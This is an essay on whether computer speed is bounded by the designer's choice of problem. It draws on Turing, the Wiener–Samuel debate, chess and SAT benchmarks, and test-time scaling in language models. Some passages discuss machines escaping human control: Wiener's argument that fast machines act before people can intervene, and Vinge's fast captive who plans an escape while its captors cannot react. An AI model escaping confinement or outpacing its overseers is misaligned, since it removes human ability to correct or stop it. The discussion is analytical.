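# Speed, Search and the Choice of Problem: Is a Fast Computer Limited by What Its Designer Chooses to Compute?

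## The two arguments and where they come from

A digital computer carries out elementary operations, such as adding or comparing two numbers, very quickly. People have drawn two opposed conclusions about the value of that speed. The *designer-limit argument* is that a computer is useful only as far as its designer chooses useful things to compute, since getting an answer sooner doesn't help if nobody needed it. The *redirection argument* is that a system with enough freedom to act can work out for itself what to compute, and can take its computation beyond what its creators foresaw. The dispute is older than the electronic computer. The English mathematician Ada Lovelace published a version of the first view in 1843, and the two sides argued in the journal *Science* in 1960 over a program that played checkers.

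### A checkers program

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote that program. From 1949 through the late 1960s, he used checkers to study how a computer might learn from experience, according to *Arthur Samuel*, a profile in *AI Magazine*. In the July 1959 *IBM Journal*, he explained how the program worked in enough detail to give each term of the dispute a definite meaning.

*Speed* is the number of elementary operations a machine performs per unit of time. Samuel ran the program on an IBM 704 and usually allowed it about 30 seconds a move. He estimated that exploring every path through a game would involve perhaps 10⁴⁰ choices of moves. A machine that examined three choices every billionth of a second would still need 10²¹ centuries. (A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so such a machine would examine roughly 10¹⁹ choices in that time.) The program therefore had to look at a very small part of the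 game and judge the rest.

It did so by *search*, which means generating candidate answers and testing them against a criterion. From the current board, the program generates each legal move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply. In the opening it looks at least three moves ahead, counting both sides' moves. It goes further along any branch where a capture or an exchange of pieces is possible, but always stops at 20 moves. It then scores the boards at the ends of the branches and works backwards using a procedure called minimax, which assumes that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program.

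A *goal*, or objective, is the criterion by which a system ranks outcomes or candidate answers. In checkers the final goal is to leave the opponent unable to move. The program can seldom search that far ahead, so Samuel gave it a formula that scores the board as a weighted sum of several features. The most important feature is the advantage in pieces, where two kings count as much as three ordinary men. Samuel had to set the sign of this term himself, and he pointed out that reversing it makes the program play "give-away" checkers, in which it plays to lose its pieces and learning makes it better at losing them.

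Suppose, for example, that move A leaves the program one or two pieces behind, depending on the reply, and move B leaves it level or two pieces ahead. The program assumes the worst reply, so it values A at −2 and B at 0, and plays B. If we reverse the sign of each score, the outcomes of A become +1 and +2, and those of B become 0 and −2. The worst cases are now +1 for A and −2 for B, so the program plays A instead, even though it has examined the same four boards at the same speed.

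Leaving something out of the goal can do damage too. With two kings against one, nearly every line of play leads to a position that the program scores as won, so an early version did not favor the line that finished the game. Samuel fixed this by subtracting a little from the score for each step of delay.

*Problem choice* is the decision about which question to use a computer for. Samuel's paper has a section explaining his choice. He preferred checkers to chess because the simpler rules of checkers let him concentrate on learning. He also wanted an activity with a definite goal and known rules, and remarked that many problems of economic importance lack these. The program had no part in that decision. It did settle smaller matters, such as which branches to follow further, but by conditions that Samuel had written and could alter by hand. Whether those smaller matters count as problem choice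 depends on how finely one divides up the problem, and much of the later disagreement depends on how one divides it.

The *designer* is the person or group that writes or trains a system and sets its goal. A *free-acting system* selects its own actions and computations without a person approving each one. Samuel's program was free-acting by that definition, since nobody approved its moves, and in one mode it played both sides of the board. But it received an opponent's moves through console switches or punched cards, and it could affect nothing outside the game. *Redirection* occurs when a system uses computation for something that its designer neither specified nor foresaw.

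The program also had two ways of learning. The first was rote learning, in which it stored boards it had met along with their scores. If it looked three moves ahead and found a stored board, that board's score already reflected a further three moves, so the search in effect reached six. The second way mattered more to the controversy. Samuel supplied a list of features he thought relevant to the game, which he described as both redundant and incomplete, and left the program to find their weights and most of their signs. He reported that after 8 or 10 hours of machine play, a computer could learn to play better than the person who had written the program.

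### Lovelace and Turing

Lovelace was writing about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed and never completed. The engine, she wrote, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform." Most later readers met the remark through Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in which he dated her memoir to 1842. Turing noted in a footnote that the popular version adds the word "only", so that a machine can *only* do what we know how to order it to do. Lovelace denied in her first sentence that the engine originates anything, but in her second she described what it can do without addressing whether it can do more.

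Turing first agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had argued in 1949 that Lovelace's remark did not rule out electronic equipment that would "think for itself". She had seen no evidence that a machine could originate anything, but that did not show that none could. Turing added that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine that moves by distinct steps through a finite number of states. So if any such machine can originate something, the Analytical Engine could have done so too, given a suitable program and enough storage and speed.

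The same point partly supports the other side. Turing estimated that Babbage's planned machine would have been about 100 times slower than the Manchester computer, which was itself slow by the standards of 1950. Yet he regarded all digital computers as in a sense equivalent, "considerations of speed apart." On this view, a faster computer does the same things sooner. Turing doubted that machines needed to be faster to pass for a person in conversation, and thought they needed programming instead.

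Turing then took up the complaint that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had worked out what to expect hastily and carelessly. He foresaw that a critic would credit the surprise to some creative act of Turing's, not to the machine, and the critic has a point, since surprise is a fact about the person who feels it. Turing's next argument is stronger. He thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact knows all its consequences at once, and so they see no merit in merely working consequences out. He had written a small program for the Manchester machine that took in one sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the results to predict the next.

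Turing's other answer was that a machine can learn. He proposed to program something like a child's mind and educate it, partly through signals of reward and punishment. The teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was happening inside the machine, whereas a person doing ordinary computation wants a clear picture of the machine's state at every step. Turing asked how learning could change the machine's rules if those rules describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that the basic rules stay fixed and learning changes less basic ones, which hold only for a time. Samuel's program is a clear example, since a fixed procedure adjusts its weights.

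Turing suggested that learning is a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher or some other criterion. He gave the example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can count up from 51, reaching the answer, 81, on the thirty-first try, or pick numbers at random. He thought random trial was better for learning, because many different behaviours would satisfy the teacher and a systematic search might first have to cross a huge region that contains none of them.

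Turing made two other remarks that bear on problem choice. The first was that a machine reasoning by logical rules has many permissible steps at each stage, and the choice among them makes the difference between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner," though both may be sound. The teacher might supply some of the rules that guide this choice, and the machine might produce others from its own experience. The second compared ideas to neutrons entering an atomic pile. In a small pile, the disturbance from each neutron dies away, as an idea does in a mind that merely responds to it. In a large enough pile, the disturbance grows. Turing asked whether a machine could be "supercritical" in this sense, so that one idea from outside would set off a train of others. He offered this image as something that might encourage belief, and said it was not an argument.

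### Wiener and Samuel

Ten years later, the question applied to a working machine and had practical consequences. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* on 6 May 1960, he attacked a view he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine which people have not put into it. He observed that people who held this view often concluded that a machine must always remain open to human interference and a change of policy. Wiener rejected both ideas. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers," and that this may make them dangerous as well as effective.

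Much of the case depends on time. Wiener allowed that people may be unable, in principle, to build a machine whose behaviour they could not eventually understand. But a machine acts far faster than a person within its range, and people may understand what it did only long after it has finished. A car may hit a wall before its driver can react and brake. An operator who can stop the machine also needs information showing that he should. Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere efficiently once the machine has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences* lists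 this passage among several that anticipate later discussion of risks from AI.

Wiener cited IBM's checkers machines as evidence of originality. The simplest game-playing machine gives fixed weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility, and a human opponent soon finds its play rigid. A learning machine periodically reviews its past games to find the weighting that best distinguishes wins from losses, then plays on with the new weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a machine was markedly better than the man who had programmed it. He took this to show that it had escaped its maker's fully effective control. He acknowledged that its set of factors might be rigid, and that its endgame was clumsy because it used one strategy for every stage of the game. He thought the originality lay in its tactics and in the detailed weighting.

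The result is fairly secure. Samuel's own figure was 8 or 10 hours, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* also says that the program began beating its creator quite early. But a program can beat its programmer without playing very well. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* uses Chinook, a much stronger program of the 1990s, to analyze the best-known victory of Samuel's program, over the checkers player Robert Nealey in 1962. The game was a draw until Nealey blundered. Samuel's program then made a terrible blunder too, with a move that earlier commentary had treated as a masterstroke, but Nealey failed to punish it.

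The example is more seriously limited because the program surpassed Samuel at a task that Samuel had chosen. The bottle factory likewise does the job its owner gave it, but to excess. Neither machine takes up a new question. Wiener came closest to that possibility when he described levels of policy, in which one level picks moves, the next revises the weights, and a further one determines how much of the past is still worth consulting. He saw no definite limit to how many such levels engineers might build into a machine. He also drew a comparison with slavery, doubting that anything could be both completely intelligent and completely obedient. These are reasons to expect machines that go further than the checkers program did, but he had no example of one.

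Samuel answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the main part of his reply, with some cuts. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in." Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer has specified. He argued that anyone who thought otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

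This claim may look odd coming from Samuel, whose program had just learned to beat him, but his 1959 paper gives him good grounds for it. He had fixed whether the program played ordinary or give-away checkers, and no amount of learning would have changed that. The same paper also contains the best material for a reply to him. Samuel had consistently avoided improving the program's play with standard openings or other human knowledge of technique, and he had left it to discover the weights. The machine had therefore produced something nobody put in, if "put in" covers only what a programmer knows and writes down. On a broader reading, which includes everything that follows from the rules and the games played, no machine could ever do so.

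Samuel and Wiener were to some extent arguing about different things. Samuel wanted to know whose intention a machine carries out, while Wiener wanted to know whether people would understand what it was doing in time to stop it. The bottle manufacturer would still go bankrupt even if his factory carried out only his own intentions.

Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man." Nearly twenty years later, the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on an earlier paper of Wiener's about automatic machinery. Samuel (1981) praised the paper but complained that Wiener had afterwards taken an almost paranoid turn, and judged his fears largely unjustified. He also thought Wiener's conclusion from 1952 was still valid, that the dangers of the machine were merely "those of a material embodiment of our own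 stupidities and shortcomings." So eight years before their quarrel, Wiener had held a view that Samuel could accept. Samuel disliked Wiener's later claim that machines surpass their designers by learning.

### The premises

Neither side ever laid out its case step by step. Put in order, with the gaps filled, the designer-limit argument has four premises:

- D1. A computer does only what its program specifies.
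- D2. Speed changes when a result arrives, and does not change which result it is.
- D3. A result is worth only as much as the question it answers.
- D4. The designer picks the question.

It follows that the designer's choice of what to compute bounds the computer's usefulness, however fast the machine runs.

The redirection argument also has four:

- R1. A program can fix a goal and leave the steps open.
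- R2. The machine can work out which computations serve the goal.
- R3. Nobody can know the outcome without doing the work.
- R4. A system that can act can also gather data and resources and pose new problems.

It follows that a free-acting system can take its computation beyond what its creators foresaw.

D1 is Samuel's premise, and it is ambiguous in the same way as his phrase "put in." Saying that a program specifies a result could mean that it contains the rules that lead to the result, or that the programmer had the result in mind. The learned weights were specified only in the first sense. D2 draws on Turing's equivalence of computers and holds for any computation that runs to completion. The checkers program had about 30 seconds to move, so its search was cut short. Samuel observed that looking ahead too shallowly leads to bad play. A faster machine with the same time limit would have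 looked further ahead and might have played a different move.

Nobody in the exchange disputed D3. The bottle factory suggests that D3 is too mild, if anything, because a quick and efficient answer to the wrong question can be worth less than no answer. D4 was plainly true of Samuel, who chose checkers and explained why.

On the other side, R1 simply describes the checkers program. R2 has modest support from the same program, which worked out how much weight to give each feature of the board, and from Turing's suggestion that a machine might find its own rules for ordering its reasoning. R3 is harder to establish than it looks. Turing's surprises show that he had not done the calculation, and his sixteen-figure program would baffle a person who saw only the replies. Neither shows that someone who had the instructions could not find a short cut to the outcome.

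R4 had almost no support in 1960. Samuel's program could produce new games to learn from by playing against itself, a small example of a system gathering its own data. But it could not get more machine time than Samuel allowed, or decide that another game was more worth studying.

A person can accept R1, R2 and R3 and keep every premise of the designer-limit argument except perhaps D2, because a machine that finds unforeseen means to a goal still seems to be answering its designer's question. Samuel takes roughly this position when he talks of subsidiary intentions. But if a system can pose new problems and act on them (R4), then either D4 is false or "the question" in D4 has to be as broad as the goal and include every problem the system takes up along the way. On the broad reading, the designer still picks the question but may have very little idea what the machine will compute.

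## What a faster machine adds

According to premise D2, speed changes when a result arrives but not what the result is. This is true when the amount of computation is fixed in advance. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) measured a chess program's strength by allowing it a set number of searches per move instead of a set number of seconds, so that a faster computer would do the same work and finish sooner. Tournament chess limits time instead, so a faster computer completes more searches before it has to move and may choose a different move.

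Whether D2 holds therefore depends on whether we fix the work or the time. Most practical problems have a deadline, even if it is only the length of a career, so a useful question is how much more a machine can do in a fixed time when it becomes, say, 1,000 times faster.

### The largest problem that fits

Suppose a machine can perform a billion operations in the time available, and its replacement can perform a trillion. How much larger a problem the new machine can finish depends on how fast the number of operations grows with the size of the problem, *n*.

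| Operations needed | Example | Largest *n*, old machine | Largest *n*, new machine | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | Reading *n* records once | 1 billion | 1 trillion | 1,000 times |
| *n*² | Filling in a mileage chart for *n* towns | 31,622 | 1 million | About 32 times |
| *n*³ | Updating a cube with *n* points along each side | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 times |
| 2ⁿ | Trying every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices | 29 | 39 | 10 more |

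The gains in the second and third rows are the square root and the cube root of 1,000. In the last row, each extra choice doubles the work, and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. A 1,000-fold speed-up therefore allows about ten more choices, however many the old machine could handle.

Speed makes the most difference to problems that were just out of reach. Trying every combination of 60 yes-or-no choices takes about 36 years at a billion operations a second, but 13 days at a trillion. D2 is literally true here, since both machines give the same answer, but only the faster one gives it to someone who needs it this year. With 100 choices, the faster machine cuts the time from about 40 trillion years to 40 billion, which is still too long to be useful.

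Looking ahead in a game belongs in the last row. If a program has to follow *b* moves from each position, looking *d* moves ahead means examining about *b*^*d* positions. The number *b*, called the effective branching factor, is usually much smaller than the number of legal moves, because a good program can rule out most of them without following them up. A machine that is *k* times faster can look about log *k* / log *b* moves further ahead. With a branching factor of 6, a 1,000-fold speed-up adds about four moves, two for each side. That is only slightly more than Samuel's checkers program gained when it found a stored board at the end of a three-move search.

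Programmers can lower the branching factor. *Useful data*, a page maintained by the developers of the chess program Stockfish, gives the number of positions that successive versions examined from the start of a game. Stockfish 17 examined 8,402 positions to reach a depth of 11 moves and about 9.1 million to reach 32. Examining roughly 1,080 times as many positions took it 21 moves deeper, whereas with a branching factor of 6 it would have gone only four moves deeper. (These depths are nominal, because the program skips many moves and so doesn't examine everything that could happen within 32.) An older version, Stockfish 10, needed about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach a depth of 49. On this measure, the developers' improvements helped as much as a machine several hundred times faster would have.

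### Measured returns in chess and weather forecasting

Looking deeper matters only if it leads to better moves. Chess players measure strength in Elo points. The gap between two players' ratings predicts the stronger player's average score, counting a draw as half a win. A gap of 73 points predicts a score of about 60%, and a gap of 726 predicts 98.5%.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares the strength of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power they used. A tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 Elo points, or about 73 points per doubling and 726 per 1,000-fold increase. For Go programs, the gain was 246 points per tenfold increase.

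These figures probably overstate the effect of speed, since the later programs were also better written. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal interpretation by arguing that engineers in these fields test the effect of extra computing directly. They also report that the team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov, estimated during planning that each tenfold gain in speed would add 200 points.

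A cleaner test is to play one program against itself with unequal time. The Stockfish developers gave one copy about a minute per game and the other eight times as long. In 1,000 games, the copy with more time won 561, drew 434 and lost 5, an advantage of 218 points. That is again about 73 points per doubling, but the agreement is partly luck, because the gain depends on how much time the program had to start with. Starting from about ten seconds per game, the developers' results imply that eight times as long adds roughly 390 points, or 130 per doubling.

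Braun's program had diminishing returns over a wider range. When it played the move its network preferred, without searching, its rating was 1,658. With 100 searches a move the rating rose to 2,456, and with 1,000 to 2,925. Increasing the searches to 10,000 added 189 points, and increasing them to 100,000 added another 137. (Braun ran the two largest searches partly in parallel, which may have weakened the program's play.) *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports similar tests of Obscuro, a program for a version of chess in which neither player can see the whole board. When its time was doubled from a sixteenth of a second to an eighth, Obscuro scored 56.4% over 10,000 games against a copy with half the time. Doubling from 8 seconds to 16 gave 52.3%.

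Weather forecasting has a stricter deadline, because a forecast is worthless once the weather has arrived. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks and calculate how each affects its neighbours. Halving the size of the blocks in all three dimensions takes about eight times as much computation, as in the *n*³ row of the table. A 1,000-fold speed-up would therefore allow blocks one-tenth as long in each direction. Thompson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in computing power at the US weather agency, NOAA, was associated with a drop of about a third of a degree Fahrenheit in the error of forecasts three days ahead. That error fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017.

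NOAA can also test what a faster machine would add before buying one. To see how doubling the speed would affect a forecast that must be ready in an hour, its staff can run the calculation for two hours and check whether the result is more accurate. This test would be pointless if D2 were true of forecasting.

Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power has to grow exponentially to produce linear improvement. This gives some support to the designer-limit argument, because each further gain in performance takes more additional computing power than the last. But a small improvement in a forecast can be worth a great deal to a farmer deciding when to harvest, and neither Elo points nor degrees measure that value.

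### Old and new software

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) separated the effect of hardware from that of software by running old and new software on old and new hardware. Solving a SAT problem means finding out whether any combination of true and false values for the statements in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. With *n* statements there are 2ⁿ combinations.

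The three researchers ran solvers from 1996 to 2003 and from 2016 to 2019 on two computers, one from 1999 and one from 2019. They used the same 200 problems each time and allowed 15 minutes per problem.

| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
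| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

On average, the old solvers managed 53 problems on the old computer and 80 on the new one. The new solvers managed 94 on the old computer and 191 on the new one. Fichte and colleagues concluded that progress in software had mattered at least as much as in hardware. They were cautious about generalizing this because they used a single set of problems, chosen partly because old solvers could solve some of them and new ones nearly all.

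The averages also suggest how much hardware and solver progress depend on each other. Twenty years of better hardware let the old solvers solve 27 more problems on average, and the new ones 97 more. A designer who bought the 2019 computer and kept running Grasp would have solved only three more problems, while one who also switched to MapleSat19 would have gone from 73 to 195. Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" makes a related claim about AI, that the methods that win in the long run are those able to use more computation. The value of a fast machine thus depends partly on how someone chooses to use it, although here the choice is about the method, and the 200 problems stay the same.

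### Language models

A language model produces text in short pieces called tokens, and many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model which produces tokens faster can do more reasoning in the same time. Researchers call using extra computation per question *test-time scaling*.

A language model can use extra computation in several ways. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes reasoning for longer along one line, sampling many complete answers and picking one by a vote or a check, and searching among partly finished answers. Sampling is the easiest to analyze. Suppose a model gets a problem right once in 100 attempts on average, the attempts are independent, and there is a *verifier*, a procedure that checks whether an answer meets the goal. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one correct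 answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, which is over 99.99%. If the model gets the problem right only once in a million attempts, the chance falls to about 0.1%, and if it can never produce the right answer, the chance is zero. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) therefore limits the claim that a small model can match a much larger one by using more computation to problems the small model already solves some of the time.

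The returns look much like those in chess, at least at first. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that each tenfold increase in the number of tokens adds about the same amount of accuracy, up to a point that varies with the task.

Past a certain point, more computation can make answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models with 32 billion parameters each, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. With a limit of 500 tokens, they solved 28.2% and 24.8% of the problems respectively. Raising the limit improved accuracy by smaller and smaller amounts up to 12,000 tokens, and beyond that accuracy fell. Both models date from 2025, and there's no reason to expect the same turning point in stronger ones. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language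 Models* (2026) found that models that take both pictures and text generally gained nothing from extra computation on tasks that needed no reasoning. They did worse on some tests of perception because their longer answers brought in things that were not in the picture.

So D2 can fail because more computation makes the result better or because it makes it worse. A chess program usually plays better when it searches for longer, but a language model that reasons for longer may abandon a correct answer. A faster machine with the same time limit can then give a worse result unless it stops early.

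### Worst cases and practical advantages

Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, has used growth rates like those in the lower rows of the first table to argue that computers will not suddenly race ahead of people. Most interesting problems, he says, get harder much faster than they get bigger. If designing an intelligent machine is an *n*² problem, then a machine twice as capable as its designers could produce a successor only about 70% as capable as itself. (Twice the capacity reaches a problem √2, or 1.4, times as large, and 1.4 is 70% of 2.)

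The essayist Gwern Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the growth rates Naam relies on usually describe the worst case, when someone wants an exact answer to every possible instance of a problem. Practical users seldom need that. In the travelling salesman problem, the goal is to find the shortest tour of a list of cities. Researchers have solved one instance with 85,900 cities exactly, and have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible, even though the problem is a standard example of one that becomes hopeless as the list grows. Growth rates also leave out constant factors, so one solver can be thousands of times faster than another at every problem size even if their running times grow at the same rate.

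Gwern also disputes that a small advantage in problem size means only a small advantage in the world. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3,358, while Magnus Carlsen, who may be the strongest human player ever, had peaked at 2,882. That gap predicts an average score of 94% for Komodo in a single game, and Gwern calculates that Komodo would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. The calculation ignores draws, which are common in chess, but a modest edge in each of a series of small contests can still decide a larger one. Gwern also remarks that instead of building the disappointing successor machine Naam describes, the first machine could simply copy itself and get a result 100% as capable.

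Gwern is right that complexity theory does not limit a faster machine to a small practical advantage, though it doesn't guarantee a large one either. Some of his ways around a hard problem don't depend on speed. One is to accept an approximate answer, such as a travelling-salesman route 0.05% longer than the shortest. Another is to change the problem, as when a warehouse owner paints lines on the floor so that a robot doesn't have to find its way by sight. Someone has to decide that the longer route is acceptable or that the lines are worth painting, and these decisions are small choices about which problem to solve.

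### When speed becomes a difference in kind

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought speed alone could not supply every kind of superhuman intelligence. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he used "weak superhumanity" for a mind that merely thinks faster than a person and "strong superhumanity" for something beyond that. To show the difference, he imagined speeding up a dog's mind enormously and asked whether even a thousand years of thinking like a dog would produce any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours.

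The fast dog is like the language model that can never produce the right answer. Speed gives it more thoughts per hour, which helps only if a dog can have the thought it needs. This is an intuition, and Vinge's essay also contains an example that points the other way. He describes natural selection as solving problems by trying things out in the world, thousands of times slower than people can in their heads. Natural selection has no insight, yet it produced human beings because it keeps generating new kinds of animal, whereas speeding up a dog's brain doesn't change what kind of brain it is. A general-purpose computer can run any program, so a fast one has the dog's limit only while it runs a program with that limit.

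Vinge also argued that speed alone could let a superhuman machine escape human confinement. He imagined someone locked in a house with little access to outside data, whose captors think a million times more slowly. Over a period of years, he wrote, the captive would surely find a way to escape. Ten years of planning would take about five minutes of the captors' time. The captive doesn't need to be cleverer than the captors, because they can't react in time, much as Wiener's driver can't brake before the car hits the wall. Vinge considered this only weak superhumanity.

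The philosopher Nick Bostrom draws a similar distinction in his book *Superintelligence*. As the reading-group post *Superintelligence 5* summarizes it, a *speed superintelligence* does what a person could do, but faster, while a *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds working together. Each suits different tasks, but Bostrom thinks that any of them could eventually create the others and so accomplish the same things. A fast mind of human quality, for example, might do the research needed to build a better one. If so, speed could eventually make up for a lack of quality in a mind that can do such research, but not in a dog's. Nobody has tested this, and the chess results suggest caution because each further gain in strength took a larger multiple of the work.

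The post also argues that a fast mind should do at least as well as a comparable group of slower ones. Ten people looking for a fact on the internet will find it only a little sooner than one person, but someone working ten times as fast will find it in a tenth of the time. The Stockfish developers measured a mild version of this effect when they found that the program gained 179 Elo points from using eight threads and 218 from running eight times as long on one thread.

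Economists usually care about a broader measure than chess ratings, and in September 1998 Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued on a mailing list about whether faster computers would speed up progress in general. Robin Hanson, an economist, read Vinge as claiming that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors that produce it. He objected that progress had sped up greatly over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, although human brains ran no faster. He also objected that computers had become enormously faster during the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress.

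Hal Finney, a programmer, replied that many things affect progress and that Vinge probably did not have such a simple relationship in mind. He said there was presumably a threshold below which simulations are too crude to matter much. He also suggested looking at the world's total computing power, which was still small compared with the total power of human brains but could overtake it within a few decades. Hanson answered that even if total computing power was what counted, its current growth would make the economy double perhaps every two years, and he wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

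Hanson makes a strong case that progress is not simply proportional to speed, and later work by Thompson and colleagues supports him on this. Finney's threshold is also realistic. Hardware can improve for decades without producing a useful answer to the problem with 60 yes-or-no choices, and then become fast enough to solve it in a fortnight. Vinge joined the discussion and took a middle position on *uploads*, hypothetical copies of human minds running on computers. He wrote that speeding them up would not make them greater in themselves, but "to the outside world, a form of superhumanity would exist."

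### Waiting outside the machine

Finney expected new ideas to come out of laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. Hanson replied that this had long been true, and that the rate at which people can absorb change had long been a limit on growth. A similar limit applies to a single project. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 90 days of computation and 10 of waiting for cells to grow in a dish. A machine 1,000 times faster cuts the 90 days to about two hours. The project then takes 10.09 days, which makes it 9.9 times faster, and an infinitely fast machine would make it 10 times faster.

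This is an application of *Amdahl's law*, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed as a limit on what extra processors can achieve. If a fraction *s* of the work cannot go any faster and the rest goes *k* times faster, the whole job runs 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*) times faster. When *s* is 1% instead of 10%, a 1,000-fold speed-up of the rest makes the whole job run 91 times faster.

The captive in Vinge's thought experiment would have the same difficulty. Planning an escape might take only minutes of outside time, but if the captive had to ask a captor a question, a one-minute wait for the reply would feel like almost two years.

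The formula treats *s* as fixed, but a fast thinker may be able to reduce it. If the 10 days consist of ten one-day experiments, and better analysis makes five of them unnecessary, the project takes 5.09 days and the overall gain is nearly 20. Simulation might replace other experiments, as Finney hoped. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, treats the size of the effect as an open question. In *New report*, the announcement of his 2013 paper on the economics of an "intelligence explosion", he asks how much of a bottleneck sensing and manipulating the world would be for faster thinkers.

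The wait for experiments can also grow. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* who had published experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said that the early experiments, which earned a Nobel Prize, involved putting a sheet on a surface, attaching wires and taking measurements at low temperature. A few years later, a publishable experiment meant stacking perfectly clean sheets of different materials, placing wires at exact points and then destroying the surface underneath. This is one person's account of one field, but if it is typical, the share of research that no computer can speed up grows as a subject matures.

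Sometimes the project is waiting for a person to decide. Suppose the 10 days in the example are the time the designer spends choosing which computation to run next, so that D4 remains true at every step. If the machine also made those choices, 1,000 times faster than the designer, the 100 days would shrink to 2.4 hours. If the designer keeps making them, the project takes about 100 times longer than that. With the old machine, handing the choices over would have saved 10 of the 100 days.

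## What remains to be chosen when speed is unlimited

Even with an infinitely fast computer, the 100-day project would have to wait while the designer decided what to run. Premise D3 of the designer-limit argument, that a result is worth only as much as the question it answers, implies that those decisions would then matter more than ever. D3 is hard to test on ordinary computers, because a disappointing project may have had a bad question or may have run out of time. One way round this is to suppose that computing power is unlimited and see which problems stay hard, an approach that johnswentworth (2020) explains for problems in AI safety in *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*. Extra power can't make a problem harder, since nobody has to use it. If nobody knows how to solve a problem even with unlimited power, something other than a lack of computing power must make it hard.

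### A laptop with no speed limit

*What could one do with truly unlimited computational power* is a short story that LessWrong user Yitz posted in November 2020. Someone finds a laptop on the porch, with a message from God. One input field accepts any program, and the other accepts any finite whole number, which sets how many computations the laptop performs per second. The laptop always shows the program's output, if there is any, after exactly one minute.

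Yitz had planned to continue the story, but "honestly couldn't think of all that many interesting things" to do with the laptop that people couldn't do already, and so asked for ideas. Readers suggested many, which differ in what they need besides speed.

| Proposal | What else it needs |
|---|---|
| Mining bitcoin or cracking codes | A quick check that an answer is right |
| Proving the Riemann hypothesis | Axioms and a procedure for checking proofs |
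| Finding the strongest Go program | The rules of Go |
| Simulating a cell or a brain | Physics in computable form, and measurements of what the cell or brain contains |
| Designing cures and vaccines | An accurate simulated body, and a decision about what counts as cured |
| Building a superhuman AI | A definition of success |

Go is the simplest case because the rules contain all the relevant information. One commenter suggested making every possible Go program play the others until one won, which would require no records of human games. Another pointed out that the laptop could work out the best move in every position. This would be too slow for faster games such as StarCraft, because the laptop takes a minute to answer. The owner would have to use it to find a good program small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

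Codes are nearly as easy, as long as the code-breaker can recognize the right answer. With most ciphers this is possible because wrong keys produce gibberish. But suppose someone encrypts a five-letter word by shifting each letter by a separate random amount. There are 26⁵, or 11,881,376, possible keys, and trying them all produces every five-letter string exactly once, including both HELLO and LATER. The laptop would finish the list in a minute, but its owner would know no more about the message than before.

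Yitz was sceptical about simulating a cell. Even if physicists could express all the relevant physics in computable form, the laptop's owner would need to know what a cell contains. Yitz suggested, while inviting correction, that the owner would need at least as much information as the cell's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a complete description of it. That isn't quite right, because a very short program can print every possible description up to a given length, including the correct one. The difficulty is picking it out, as with the five-letter word. Thirty yes-or-no measurements can divide the possibilities into at most 2³⁰ groups, or about a billion. If there were 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible descriptions, at least one group still contains at least 2⁹⁷⁰ of them, and the laptop has no way to determine which is correct.

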